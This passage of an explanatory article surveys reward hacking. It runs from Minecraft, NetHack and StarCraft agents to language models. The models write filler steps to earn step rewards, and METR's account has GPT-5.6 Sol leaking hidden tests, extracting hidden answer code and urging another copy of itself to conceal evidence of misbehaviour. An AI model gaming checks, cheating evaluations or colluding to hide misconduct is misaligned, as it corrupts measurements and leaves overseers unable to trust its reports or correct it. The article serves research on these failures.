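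In one attempt to help PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own changes. They warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself, but they did not report an agent doing this. With this reward, PPO still built only 3.5% of the house.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

The strongest warning about learned rewards comes from the dungeon game NetHack. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's general knowledge to reward an agent for promising events in the game.

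NetHack displays short messages about what is happening, such as a door opening or a monster dying. Klissarov and colleagues showed Llama 2, a language model, 500,000 pairs of these messages and asked which message in each pair suggested more progress. They trained a smaller model to turn these preferences into a reward. Llama 2 didn't have to play the game or watch every step of training.

The researchers also limited rewards for repetition:

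reward = score / N³

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. However often the message appears, its rewards add up to at most about 1.2 times the first. Without this rule, agents fell into endless loops, trying to interact with weapons and armour that their controls didn't allow them to use.

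Motif's results at first seemed to be a success for learned rewards. Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. They also behaved more like people. Agents trained on the score killed their own pet in 99.4% of games because this earned points. Agents trained only on Motif's reward did so in about 33% of games, although the rate varied widely between training runs.

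Klissarov and colleagues then combined Motif's reward with a reward for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent received 50 points when the software detected the Oracle next to it. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The original paper gives the agent's success rate as about 30%, while Dharna and colleagues give about 40%.

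When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned this sequence instead:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears. This monster's body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
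4. Wait while the hallucination changes the monster's appearance, until it looks like the Oracle.

The software checked which character appeared to be next to the agent, not which one was actually there, so it recorded a success and awarded the 50 points.

The flaw was in the task's own success check, which existed before Motif. Agents trained only on the task's reward never found it, probably because they didn't survive long enough or try enough unusual actions. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive, fight and explore, and these skills let it find the flaw. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that seemed reasonable separately produced the exploit when combined.

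The same thing could happen with MineRL's furnace loop, which many of the 2019 agents couldn't reach. Better exploration would have made agents more likely to exploit the bug, even with the same reward. The fact that weak agents don't exploit a reward is therefore poor evidence that it is safe for stronger ones.

A better language model doesn't necessarily help with this kind of fault. Agents rewarded by the largest version of Llama 2 passed the Oracle check much more consistently than those rewarded by smaller versions. Since the agent usually passed by hallucinating, the larger model may simply have made it better at exploiting the loophole.

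Klissarov and colleagues fixed the success check so that finding the Oracle counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. With the same kind of learned reward from Motif, agents could still complete the corrected task, although less often.

The researchers also reworded the instructions to the language model, keeping nearly the same meaning. With the original success check still in place, the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The same rewording made no significant difference on the game-score task. A designer comparing the two sets of instructions would have had no obvious way to tell which would lead to the exploit.

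## How closely do the Minecraft failures resemble reward misspecification elsewhere?

The Minecraft failures closely resemble failures in other video games and, more loosely, some in the training and testing of language models. In all three settings, an agent can earn the same reward repeatedly, earn a lot of reward without reaching the goal, or pass a faulty check. The rewards are easiest to fix in Minecraft because the game records exactly what the player has made.

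| Fault | Minecraft | Other games | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result pays repeatedly | Placing a furnace and picking it up again | Circling for targets that reappear; letting enemy shields regrow | Adding reasoning steps that each earn reward |
| The reward stops short of the goal | Making iron pickaxes reliably but never finding a diamond | Killing monsters on the early levels of a dungeon | Replying "Thank you" instead of solving the problem |
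| The check accepts a false result | A crafting table that doesn't work | A monster that only looks like the target | Extracting the hidden answer to a test |

Two of the Minecraft entries are weaker evidence than the rest, which all describe behaviours that trained systems produced. A person found the furnace loop, and no report shows that an agent learned to use it. The steady policy that never finds a diamond is an invented example.

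### Results that pay more than once

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but its average score was still about 20% higher than human players', according to a 2016 post that Dharna and colleagues quote.

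The boat's loop in the lagoon works like MineRL's furnace loop, and rewarding each target only once per race would have prevented it. Both loops depend on the game as well as the reward, so a designer who reads only the list of rewards could miss either one. The boat could circle because the targets came back, and a Minecraft player can repeat the furnace reward because the game lets players pick furnaces up.

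Rewards for fighting can also create loops. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each soldier. By default, the agents earn reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. Soldiers of one race, the Protoss, have shields that slowly recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that trained agents let Protoss enemies recover their shields and then damaged them again instead of killing them.

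*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what seems to be the same exploit in a battle between three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range. The Stalkers can win by shooting and then retreating, which also lets them keep an enemy alive for as long as they like. After brief training, the agents won almost every battle. Their average return then rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

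The published reward amounts show why this pays. In the version that *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) uses, agents earn 10 points for each kill and 200 for defeating the whole enemy team, as well as points for damage. Suppose a shield absorbs 50 points of damage. Stripping it five times earns 250 points, more than the 210 for killing the last enemy and winning. (The shield value is only for illustration, and the amounts are those before the software scales them down.)

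Subtracting a point for every shield point that regenerates would cancel this gain, just as MineRL's Navigate task subtracts points for walking away from the target.

Rewarding each event only once offers no protection if the software can't detect repeats. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden (2024) trained to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, it earned a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from every screen it had already seen. The agent soon left the first room, but then stayed in the starting town near animated water, flowers and walking characters, because their movements kept producing screens that counted as new, much as a picked-up furnace did in MineRL. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

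### Rewards that stop short of the goal

Like Minecraft, NetHack requires a chain of difficult steps, and its goal is even further away. The goal, called Ascension, is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents reach it so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

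In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a NeurIPS contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues present this as a failure of the score to measure progress towards Ascension.

The closest Minecraft comparison to the NetHack agents is the steady policy that collects 11 items and never looks for a diamond. ObtainDiamond rewards each item only once, so this policy's return can't exceed 547 points however long it plays. The NetHack reward also let agents score without pursuing the goal, but it had a second fault, because they could keep adding to their score for as long as monsters kept coming.

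It is less clear how much the score held these agents back. A weak agent that went deeper might have died sooner, with no better chance of reaching the amulet. To show that the score caused the problem, someone would need to find a policy that the agents could learn and that made more progress while scoring fewer points.

### Checks that accept the wrong result

VPT's false crafting table and Motif's hallucinated Oracle both satisfied a check without producing the result the designers wanted. The important difference is that the false table passed the check for an early milestone, so the agent then missed the rewards for pickaxes and stone, while the hallucinated Oracle passed the check for the final goal, when the agent had no later rewards to miss.

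Later rewards can discourage an agent from faking an early item, but only if the fake item is useless for the next step. No reward follows the final check, so a designer should test that check most carefully.

The StarCraft agents also found a way to pass the final check. Jakob Foerster, another researcher on that benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaped rewards. The rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them, so the victories were real but the trained policy had contributed almost nothing.

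This case suggests that removing the shaping is not always enough to prevent exploits. A reward for winning alone has fewer parts to get wrong, but it still depends on the software around the task. The researchers fixed the fault by changing what happened at the boundary.

Agents that practise inside a learned world model can also appear to succeed by exploiting the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. Dharna and colleagues quote their finding that the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Dreamer 4 also practised only inside a world model, so it has to be tested in Minecraft itself, where it can't get a diamond by exploiting the model's errors.

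### When two rewards must disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward can never mislead. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the average return under one and lowers it under the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here π and π′ are two policies, J₁ is the average return under the proxy, and J₂ is the average return under the true goal. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

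Their main result covers all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random. Over that set, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy scores the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.

**Example – an iron pickaxe and a diamond**

A designer values an iron pickaxe at 1 point and a diamond at 10, but the proxy reward gives 1 point for the pickaxe and 2 for the diamond. An agent that gets the diamond also gets the pickaxe.

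| Policy | Value to the designer | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the pickaxe and stop | 1 | 1 |
| Always get the diamond | 11 | 3 |
| Get the diamond in 20% of episodes, and nothing in the rest | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, but it ranks the fourth below a guaranteed pickaxe, even though the designer would prefer the fourth. Switching from the fourth policy to the second raises an agent's proxy return from 0.6 to 1 but lowers its value to the designer from 2.2 to 1.

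The designer prefers the gamble when it succeeds more than 9% of the time (1/11), but the gamble has the higher expected proxy reward only above 33% (1/3). Between those rates, the proxy ranks the two options in the opposite order from the designer. To match the designer's ranking of every policy, the proxy must reward the diamond ten times as much as the pickaxe.

All the amounts are invented, and the example leaves out discounting.

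The proxy would be safe if the agent could use only the first three policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. The designer's own proxy may not be unhackable, however.

Ruling out random choices isn't enough in Minecraft, because the worlds vary. A policy that always acts the same way in the same situation may still find a diamond in only 20% of worlds, so the problem in the example recurs. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help either, because the theorem covers both sets.

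The recipes do restrict what an agent can achieve, and this helps a designer more. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, rewarding each room equally is safe for policies that always clean the same rooms. If the last room is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2.5 to the owner) than by cleaning the last one alone (worth 3).

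A Minecraft agent can't usually choose items so freely. It needs wood before stone and stone before iron, so agents collect items in mostly the same order, and one with more items earns more total reward as long as every item's reward is positive. Found ingots are an exception, because an agent that uses them to get a diamond may have only seven of the 12 items. If every item earns the same reward, that agent scores below one that has 11 items and no diamond.

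Exact potential-based shaping falls under the theorem's exception, because the shaped reward and the original one rank all policies alike.

Skalse and colleagues accept that the theorem sets a strict standard. A proxy counts as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only slightly, or only about policies that no agent would learn. Hackability is therefore a reason to test a proxy, but it doesn't mean that an agent will exploit it.

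### Does a more capable agent make matters worse?

Agents often exploit flawed proxy rewards, but this depends on how much reward they can get by doing the task as intended. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately wrote flawed proxies for several environments. Agents hacked the proxy in five of the nine settings. In some training runs, the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

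The agents fighting the Zealots similarly learned to win before they learned to let the shields regrow. The navigation agents that kept turning round near their goal also began doing so late in training.

VPT's false crafting seems to show the opposite pattern. According to Dharna and colleagues, the VPT researchers saw it when they started training from the foundation model, but not from the more skilled early-game model. This compares two starting points, and nobody has reported a single agent that stopped false crafting.

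A simple calculation can explain both patterns. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for completing the intended route and nothing for failing it. One shortcut earns it 2 points once and ends all further progress. Another is a loop that earns it 15 points by the end of the episode.

| Success rate on the honest route | Average honest return | Best choice if the only shortcut pays 2 | Best choice if the only shortcut is the loop |
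|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Shortcut | Loop |
| 50% | 5 | Honest route | Loop |
| 100% | 10 | Honest route | Loop |

The one-time shortcut becomes a bad choice once the agent succeeds at the intended task more than 20% of the time, but the loop never does, however skilled the agent becomes.

VPT's false table resembles the one-time shortcut. CoastRunners resembles the loop, because circling in the lagoon scored higher than was possible by completing the course normally. The furnace bug fits the same pattern, as do the regrowing shields if a battle lasts long enough.

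Motif's agent is harder to classify. Finding the real Oracle was worth 50 points and so was hallucinating it, so the choice depended on which was quicker and more reliable. Hallucinating could take thousands of turns. An agent that could reach the real Oracle quickly might have done better by going there, but the agents in the experiment weren't that skilled.

Motif showed that greater skill also helps an agent discover shortcuts. As an agent improves, it could therefore use a one-time shortcut more at first and then less. A designer who tests only a very strong agent may miss the stage at which the exploit would have stopped other agents from learning.

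### Rewards for each step of reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. A developer can reward a model only for a correct final answer, which resembles rewarding a Minecraft agent only for obtaining a diamond. Alternatively, a second model, called a process reward model, can score every step of the reasoning, which resembles milestone rewards.

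An important difference is that a language model rewarded for each step can create more chances to earn reward, because it chooses how many steps to write and what to put in them. A MineRL agent can't add to its list of 12 rewarded items.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model's return is the sum of its step rewards. They trained a process reward model on steps that people had marked as right or wrong, then used it to train three versions of Qwen2.5 on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

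One nine-step answer from their training shows the fault. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with mistakes. The published figures imply that the planning steps earned a total of 2.71 points and the solution steps lost 0.17. The whole answer earned 2.54, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the planning steps. It could have scored higher still by adding more of them, since each earned between 0.75 and 0.99.

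With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and the models similarly learned to write about a problem without solving it.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest reward of any step, so that one bad step determined the value of the whole answer. Extra planning steps then earned nothing. They also tried supplying correct final answers for a tenth of the problems. The results for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model were:

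| Training reward | Average accuracy on five tests | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | – |
| Sum of the step rewards | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
| Lowest step reward | 49.3% | Began to be exploited at step 270 |
| Correct final answer only | 48.3% | Stable |
| Lowest step reward, plus final answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | Stable |

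Adding the final answers didn't rescue the summed version, which collapsed just as early with them.

Like milestones, the step rewards made learning faster. With the lowest-step rule, models needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of those rewarded for final answers. The best final score was 5 points higher than with final-answer rewards alone, but 4.5 of those points came from one of the five tests (arithmetic). The combination also beat the next-best reward on the two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points. All these scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any damage from later exploitation.

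The lowest-step rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Models trained on step rewards alone eventually gave empty replies or wrote things like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scored these replies as harmless first steps even though nothing followed them.

The new rule stopped the model from gaining by adding good steps, but the model could still gain by leaving out steps where it might make a mistake. The worst step in the nine-step answer scored −0.70, whereas the three planning steps alone would have had a minimum of 0.75. In Minecraft, by contrast, milestone rewards add up, so an agent that stopped after its first log would get only 1 point out of 1,571.

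In a further run with doubled step rewards, the final-answer checker accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these answers no reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. The Minecraft agent that looked away from lava had responded to a new penalty in a similar way.

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of this field, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that every added shaping reward gives a model something new to exploit. They consider rewards for the final result harder to hack because these have fewer parts. The survey includes no experiments of its own, and the StarCraft agents that handed over control show that rewards for the final result can still be hacked.

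It also points to a technical difference from Minecraft. Nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of 1, so a reward at the end of an answer counts as much as one at the start, whereas discounting shrinks the value of a diamond 10,000 steps away. Because delay doesn't reduce the reward, only the length limit and any separate penalties discourage the model from adding rewarded steps.

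Reward hacking doesn't appear in every language model and, as with VPT, the starting model seems to affect whether an agent takes a shortcut. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, and suspect that their Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalised it much more readily.

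### When cheating changes the measurement

Exploits can also distort a test that is not used in training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

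The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

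Scoring problems in the MineRL contest were much easier to correct than METR's. When the live leaderboard doubled every reward, the organisers could halve the scores, and the ranking stayed the same. METR can't correct its figure by a fixed amount, because a model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to complete it honestly.

This case also differs from the training failures because METR didn't train GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks. The results therefore don't show which reward, if any, taught it to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

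### Where the comparison fails

A Minecraft item is easy to check exactly. The game's crafting record was correct about VPT's crafting table even when the inventory was not. A step of reasoning has no such record, so another model or a person has to judge it. Even METR, which had the model's written reasoning, describes only the cheating it detected.

Researchers also agree on what success in ObtainDiamond means, so it is possible to calculate that equal rewards rank the wrong policy first. Language models, however, are often trained for several conflicting aims, such as being helpful, accurate and brief. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually combine these aims with fixed weights, and that people disagree considerably when they judge creative work. Until the designer decides how much each aim matters, there is no correct ranking of policies to compare with the one the reward produces.

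Mistakes in Minecraft do little harm, since an agent that falls into lava just starts another episode. Researchers can let an agent exploit a reward, watch the recording, fix the reward and train again. Doing the same with a model that people already use for real work is much riskier.

Repairing the reward each time a failure appears may also teach a language model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI gave METR reports of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that the misconduct was easy to see. It says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In Minecraft, by contrast, a designer can check whether the furnace loop has stopped by replaying the episode and counting the furnaces.
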